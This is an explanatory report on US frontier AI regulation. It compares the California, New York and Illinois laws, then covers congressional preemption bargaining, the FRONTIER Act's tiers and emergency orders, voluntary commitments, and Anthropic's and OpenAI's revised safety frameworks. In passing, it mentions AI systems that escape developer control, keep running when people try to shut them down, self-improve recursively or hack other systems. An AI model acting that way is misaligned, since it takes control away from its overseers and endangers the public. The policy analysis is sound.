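Suppose a developer had $600 million in revenue last year and has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. California, New York and Illinois would all classify that developer as a large frontier developer. The table shows its main duties once all three laws fully apply in 2028. "NY office" means the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and "IL agency" means the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

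| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | Do they coincide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish online; publish changes within 30 days | The same | The same | Yes |
| Report on each new model | Publish by the release date | The same | The same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | Almost |
| Risks from internal use | Normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months, to the NY office | Normally every three months, to the IL agency | Timing only |
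| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to the NY office | Within 72 hours, to the IL agency and attorney general | No |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same | Yes |
| Statement of owners and contacts | None | Every two years, to the NY office | Every year, to the IL agency | No |
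| Independent audit | None | None | Every year; publish the report and send it to the IL agency and attorney general within 30 days | Illinois only |
| Anonymous channel for employees | Monthly updates to the employee | None in the RAISE Act | Monthly updates to the employee | California and Illinois |

Now suppose the developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028 that it lost control of the model and that someone was injured as a result. The danger has passed, so the 24-hour rule does not apply. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 9 March, and to California by 21 March. The three states define the incident in almost the same words, so the developer could probably send one report to all four recipients by Thursday.

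If the developer also broke its own published framework, each state's attorney general could separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation, for a total of up to $3 million, or 0.5% of the company's revenue.

### Whether the states are converging

Lawyers describe the same three laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, because developers offer their models across the country. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as another part of an emerging patchwork.

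The example mostly supports Davis Wright Tremaine's view. The laws share their thresholds, their definition of catastrophic risk and the ten subjects of a safety framework. Most of the differences are additions, so the developer can satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule on each point. Few large developers could avoid these states, which legislators estimate make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

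However, Levi and colleagues are right about the administrative work. The developer needs three sets of government contacts, two ownership statements on different schedules, and an audit for one state. The states are converging on what a developer must do about risk, but they are building separate systems to supervise developers. New York can also write regulations, which could widen the differences without another vote in the legislature.

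The states also differ on which federal rules they would accept in place of their own. California and New York may let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but the states' other requirements would still apply. Illinois would let a federal rule replace its entire law, but only if that rule also required independent audits.

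## How the US Congress is bargaining over federal rules and state powers

AI companies want Congress to replace state laws on frontier AI with one set of national rules. Safety groups and many legislators want binding safety duties in return, and some refuse to give up strong state laws at all. Federal politicians have proposed several such deals since 2025, but Congress had passed none by early December 2026.

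### Ceilings and floors

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on a subject. Ceiling preemption bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal one, while floor preemption allows stricter state rules and overrides only weaker ones.

Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. That rule would override California's 15-day deadline whether it was a floor or a ceiling. If another state required a report within 48 hours, its rule would remain in force under a floor but not under a ceiling. The industry prefers a ceiling because, under a floor, developers would still have to check every state's deadline.

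Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made the industry's case at a conference on 1 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He warned that states could define AI products differently, and said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do it. He said the goal was "a harmonized national approach", not preemption for its own sake.

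CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It is also a poor measure of the value of preempting frontier laws, because only a few of the 131 state AI laws that CCIA counted as enacted in 2025 concern frontier models.

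Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same conference that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. He said ordinary legal principles would then settle any direct conflict between state and federal rules. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups sent Senate leaders their minimum terms: safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves states free to add rules.

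### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led an attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. This first proposal offered supporters of regulation almost nothing in return. The House passed a version, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

President Trump and Republican leaders sought a ban on state AI rules again that November, and considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The consumer group Public Citizen replied that Congress should create "a regulatory floor" instead, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt also failed. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that by March 2026, Republicans hoped to attach preemption to a package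 of child safety bills.

Trump had meanwhile acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, as Butler pointed out within days, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may still influence a state. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced the law with a lighter one before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the new version drops important safety and testing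 requirements. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the lawsuits influenced the change.

### What the White House offered in March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that, in exchange for preemption, the framework offered protections for children, limits on energy costs for consumers, and a way for people to stop others from copying their voice or likeness. States would keep their general laws, including those protecting children and consumers, and could still decide where companies build data centres.

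These offers might have won over some Republicans who had opposed the moratorium, but they did not address the safety groups' concerns. The framework recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI and relied on existing agencies and industry-led standards. Schruers welcomed the framework and warned against rules "not calibrated for risk". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

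### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more balanced offer on 4 June. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also covered education, jobs and research. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Bloomberg Government, they argued that AI risks cross state lines and that only a law written by both parties would outlast changes of government.

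According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, much as California does. It would have gone further than California by requiring them to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to check whether they were complying and whether the framework was good enough. It would also have protected contractors who report violations of federal AI law, whereas California's SB 53 does not protect contractors.

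In return, for three years states could not enforce laws specifically about developing AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. Trahan's office said the draft would replace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois and also affect two other California laws, on training data and watermarking AI content (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the state frontier laws would survive. Trahan's office is the better source because she co-wrote the draft.

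Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Representative Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Lieu's objection was awkward for the sponsors because he and Obernolte had previously led a bipartisan House task force on AI. The White House was also unlikely to help, because it had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

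On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze in a joint letter. They predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize" the clause in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. Their fear is reasonable because development and use are hard to separate. A state law requiring chatbots to refuse to give children instructions for self-harm would regulate a product in use, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue that the law regulates development.

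Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". This fairly describes the clause on development. She also claimed that the draft gave up child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return". That is too strong, because the draft kept general laws and included audits that California and New York do not require.

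### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The draft would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it into 11 bills. Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the part on frontier safety as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, the same month as the Hugging Face attack. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

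| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
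| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety measures at least every six months |

A company has to pass both financial tests to move up a tier. For example, a new developer that has spent $6 billion in three years but earned only $40 million stays in the lowest tier until its revenue passes $50 million, then moves to the middle one. California, New York and Illinois would not put their main duties on this company until its annual revenue passed $500 million, so the federal bill would cover it much sooner.

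The bill uses two kinds of outside check. The yearly auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, as an Illinois auditor would. The verification organisation assesses whether the framework and the company's other safety measures are adequate. None of the three state laws requires an assessment of adequacy. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks.

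But the standard for adequacy is open to criticism. A very large developer's safety measures are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster and will otherwise produce $5 billion in benefits. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model would pass a simple comparison of expected benefits and losses. An auditor might reasonably give the disaster more weight, but the bill does not require this.

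Verification organisations would be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. This could encourage experts to enter a risky business, but it would also remove one reason to be careful. The government would mainly punish an organisation by revoking its licence, for example if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

The bill also defines incidents more broadly than California does. Loss of control over a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does unauthorised access to its weights. So OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of realising what had happened.

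### How an emergency order would work

The June draft's summary lists no power to stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce that power when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or approaching risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The order can cover training, release or use inside the company. If the Secretary issued a first order on 1 March 2027, the procedure would be as follows:

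1. Referral. A verification organisation that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. Provisional order. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, then gives the developer notice and a chance to respond or fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, here on 1 March.
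3. Hearing. The developer has ten days, until 11 March, to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest, and must show adequate evidence for the order.
4. Expiry. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is earlier. The Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.
5. Final order. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
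6. Release. The Secretary must lift the order when the developer meets the conditions stated in it or the imminent risk has passed. If the developer asks for its removal, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.
7. Court review. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise.

Unless the order says otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Breaking the order can cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations can lead to up to ten years in prison.

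The procedure would also benefit developers, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials had stopped the launch of Anthropic's Fable model on that ground, for example, they would have had to give written reasons and meet the deadlines. Officials could still try to use another power by describing the danger as less than an imminent catastrophic risk.

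Developers have the least protection at the start of the process. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order is issued, except on constitutional claims. The Secretary could therefore delay a release for up to 45 days and let the order lapse without ever having to defend it in an ordinary court case.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law on fewer subjects than the June draft, but for longer. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk, and this ban has no end date. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets in its summary of the July bill. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and enforce general laws. California's whistleblower protections might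 also survive, since whistleblowing is not on the list of preempted subjects.

Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose own bill the White House opposed, objected to the FRONTIER Act on 1 December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the June draft, but his argument applies even more strongly to a ban with no expiry date. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but wants states to keep authority over subjects such as child safety, deepfakes and fraud.

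Trahan revised her proposal on 19 November, about two weeks after the elections. Her new summary calls for floor preemption, which would let state laws stricter than the federal bill remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision also expands incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop new AI models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

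| Subject | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Main duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Three tiers, based on computation, revenue and AI spending | No change reported |
| Independent audits | Licensed organisation checks compliance and adequacy | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; licensed organisation also assesses very large ones | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |
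| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | More reporting |
| Emergency orders | None in the summary | Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model | No change reported |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | No change reported |
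| Preemption | State laws aimed at developing AI models, for three years | State duties for developers on transparency, audits and incidents, with no end date | Only state laws weaker than the bill |

The revision meets the safety groups' demand for a floor, but it takes away most of what the industry wanted in return. If Illinois demanded monthly audits, for example, developers would have to comply whatever the federal rule required. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

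A federal floor would also require courts to decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal one, which may be unclear. For example, a state might require a report within 48 hours but only after someone has been injured, while the federal law allows 72 hours and covers every loss of control. The state law would then be stricter than the federal law on timing but looser on which incidents must be reported. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by specifying whether courts should compare whole laws or individual duties.

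### What the developers want from Congress

Large developers now support more federal regulation than they did during the fight over SB 1047, but they still want it to displace some state rules. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party audits.

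Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft of a bill that Anthropic wrote and shared with members of Congress. The framework behind the draft covers companies that have very large models and either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget of more than $1 billion. The draft would require safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. It would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, which are roughly the subjects that the FRONTIER Act covers.

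Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act differ most over who can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce order a stop first and defend the order later. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Requiring a judge's approval would better protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it might use up valuable hours if a model had already escaped its developer's control.

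Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a further outline for legislation on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he proposed requiring risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and letting the government block unsafe ones. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

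### How the November elections changed the bargaining

Before the elections, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and Trahan needed a Republican partner to get a hearing. Democrats then won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From January 2027, they can choose which bills advance and could pass a floor bill in the House without Republican votes.

The Senate and the president are harder obstacles. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, and at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Trump favours self-policing by the industry and signed a voluntary accord with its leaders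 in September. He still has considerable power to insist on a ceiling or on lighter duties.

State laws stay in force if Congress does nothing, so the industry's position is weaker than these numbers suggest. Democrats also won six more governorships and full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. Developers can therefore expect more state bills while they wait for a federal deal. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP that new state laws were one reason she was more optimistic about federal rules (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

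Wiblin, who favours stronger AI rules, suggests that Democrats could start with less contested measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They could also attach provisions to bills that Congress has to pass, as Republicans tried to do with their ban on state rules. If this worked, companies might face federal duties without preemption of state rules, which gives them a reason to negotiate a complete package sooner.

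### Rival proposals for the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it has plenty of competition:

- Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, the same day as Trahan's revision. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents it as a broad safety bill in preparation. Maloy is a Republican from Utah, and Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, helps lead a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members.
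- Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Their bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down.
- Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Employees who released unauthorised systems could face criminal penalties.
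- Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter, as national banks do. Congress itself would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and charters would need approval again every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents.

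Lieu also plans to keep pressing for his AI Kill Switch Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in September that John Thune, then the Republican Senate majority leader, was working on an AI safety bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz had led the push for the moratorium on state laws only a year earlier.

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House in January. He proposes independently verified safety standards, fines for violating them, and whistleblower protections. Independent verification would go further than SB 53, which lost its audit requirement before it passed.

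### Where the negotiations stood in December 2026

In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and possibly a December House vote on a combined package. On 4 December, AP reported that legislators had not agreed on whether federal rules should preempt state ones or on which core ideas a final bill should contain. Any bill that Congress does not pass before new members take office on 3 January 2027 expires and has to be reintroduced. Trahan could then introduce the version with a floor as a new bill.

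Democrats also have to decide who will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, said in October that he had not ruled out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. The Senate has not settled this question either.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with the White House's March framework, for example on protecting children and limiting electricity costs. He doubted they could do so and still satisfy their voters. At the conference on 1 December, Schruers expected some federal progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, and he plans to reintroduce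 his bill in the Utah legislature next session.

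## How companies and governments agree on voluntary commitments

While Congress has argued over federal rules, presidents of both parties have asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. Such commitments range from one-page agreements with a government to long safety frameworks that a company writes for itself.

### Why both sides accept them

Companies and governments can agree on voluntary commitments quickly. A president and a few chief executives can agree on a page of promises without a vote in Congress, while the EU took more than three years to turn the Commission's proposal into a law in force. Voluntary commitments are also easy to change. Anthropic revised its safety framework four times between April and July 2026, while California's legislature would have to pass a bill to change a single threshold in SB 53.

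Companies also hope to avoid legislation, or at least influence it. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had wanted its 2023 framework to become an industry standard or inform legislation, and it believes the framework helped inform the rules in California, New York and the EU. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to put existing commitments into law, which supports part of this account.

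Governments get some cooperation from companies they may lack the votes to regulate. In exchange, they accept weak enforcement.

| Agreement | Who agreed | Main promises | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The Biden administration and seven companies, later 16 | Test models before release, protect model weights, share information about risks | Mostly publicity |
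| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The British and South Korean governments and 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework and hold back models whose risks are too high | Mostly publicity |
| Executive order, June 2026 | President Trump gave the order, and developers choose whether to take part | Give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | No penalty for declining |
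| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump and six companies | Set up internal controls, an internal oversight team, outside audits and a board committee | No legal penalty |

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced eight commitments that his administration had negotiated with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Besides the promises in the table, the companies agreed to develop ways of marking AI-generated content and to report publicly on what their models could do. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

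Sixteen companies had joined the 2023 commitments by August 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. That month OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, test their major new models before and after release. These agreements were also voluntary, but they gave government scientists a role in testing, which the 2023 commitments had mostly left to companies.

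The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to decide what level of risk from its models would be intolerable and how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. This promise is stronger than any in the 2023 commitments, but each company sets its own limit and decides whether it has reached it.

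### What studies of compliance found

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

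The study measures public evidence of compliance, which is all that a voter or legislator can normally see. A developer with excellent security for its model weights would still score zero if it published nothing about that security, and some secrecy about security is sensible.

A second study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded twelve of the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the weakness was common to the whole industry. The study graded the written plans, so a company could score well while ignoring its own framework.

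### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. He had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that he withdrew it when technology leaders had already assembled at the White House for the ceremony. He said he was concerned that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

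The earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days of access to new models, and the final order cut this to at most 30, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026). The change evidently benefited developers, but these accounts do not show whether any of them asked for it.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the review. It would work as follows:

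1. The government develops classified tests of cyber capabilities and sets a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.
2. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
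4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. Because the tests are classified, a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model is covered, whereas it can with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

The order gives no agency the power to require a licence or advance approval. But TechTarget describes the scheme as "voluntary on paper", and this caution seems justified because Anthropic's Fable launch was reportedly halted in the same month. A developer that declines a voluntary review could still have its launch delayed.

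The reviews may also build on existing work. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, already had voluntary agreements with major developers to check models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. The Trump administration has therefore continued a practice that began under Biden, though it has rejected most of his approach to AI regulation.

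### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, after that summer's hacking incidents, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

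Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to prevent them from unintentionally hacking other systems. An internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of independent directors receives both sets of findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. Two companies could therefore hire very different auditors and both keep their promise.

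Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little unfair, since the promise of outside audits goes beyond anything in SB 53. But nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord, as a state can for breaking SB 53.

The clause on future work may be the most important. Under it, the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, which governments could later write into law. Six companies would then have written the first draft, and legislators would be amending someone else's text, as they did in earlier negotiations.

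### How Anthropic rewrote its own framework

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any government required such a document. In it, the company made if-then promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to meet a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. If the safeguards were not ready, it would stop training more powerful models until they were.

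| Version | What Anthropic added | What it loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
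| 2.2, May 2025 | No new duties | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, at the third safety level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A public safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and some outside review | The general pledge to pause |

Anthropic made some of the changes after it had trouble following its own policy. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic techniques out of some tests, which could make a model look less capable than it was. The company judged the added risk to be minimal. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that the old deadline had led to rushed testing. That explanation is plausible, but the extension also shows how easily a company can respond to breaking its own rule by relaxing it.

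Version 3.0 changed the policy much more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the old policy as setting out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, along with a commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished after more powerful models had come out. Governments had moved slowly, and one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace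 of development.

The pledge to delay now depends on competitors. Version 3.4, the July 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, requires a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which is roughly one that could dramatically accelerate AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
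- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model and expects a competitor with poor safeguards to finish its own two months later. Neither clause applies, so the policy does not require a delay. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still choose to pause, but a company can do that without a policy.

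Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would instead rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still thought abandoning the commitments openly was better than breaking them later. Anthropic is right that a lone pause might achieve little if competitors carried on. But the pledge was valuable because it would have applied when pausing would hurt the company, and the new version is most likely to let the company continue in those same circumstances.

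Anthropic has acted on the new promises. It published a *Risk Report* (2026) in August, as the policy required. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by 6 October Anthropic had also built an automated method of finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards, a goal due in January 2027. However, Anthropic chose these goals and grades its own progress.

The threshold for automated research has been harder to settle. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. All these revisions came within five months.

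In November, Anthropic reportedly changed its share prospectus from saying that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development to saying that it "has met" it. The evidence is weak, because Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written, human-reviewed article, attributes this to another organisation. The article also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before it listed its shares. If the prospectus does refer to the policy's threshold, the two clauses on delay could now apply, and Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that it heavily redacts.

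OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has a similar structure. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. That version also made OpenAI's requirements depend on what competitors do, ten months before Anthropic's framework did. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

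### How a voluntary framework becomes binding

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes a company's own commitments legally binding without requiring legislators to agree on what a good framework contains.

It also gives the company a reason to promise less, or to word its promises vaguely. If a draft framework requires monthly tests for cyberattack capabilities, a careful lawyer would probably suggest testing "when appropriate" instead, because an attorney general would struggle to show the company had broken that promise.

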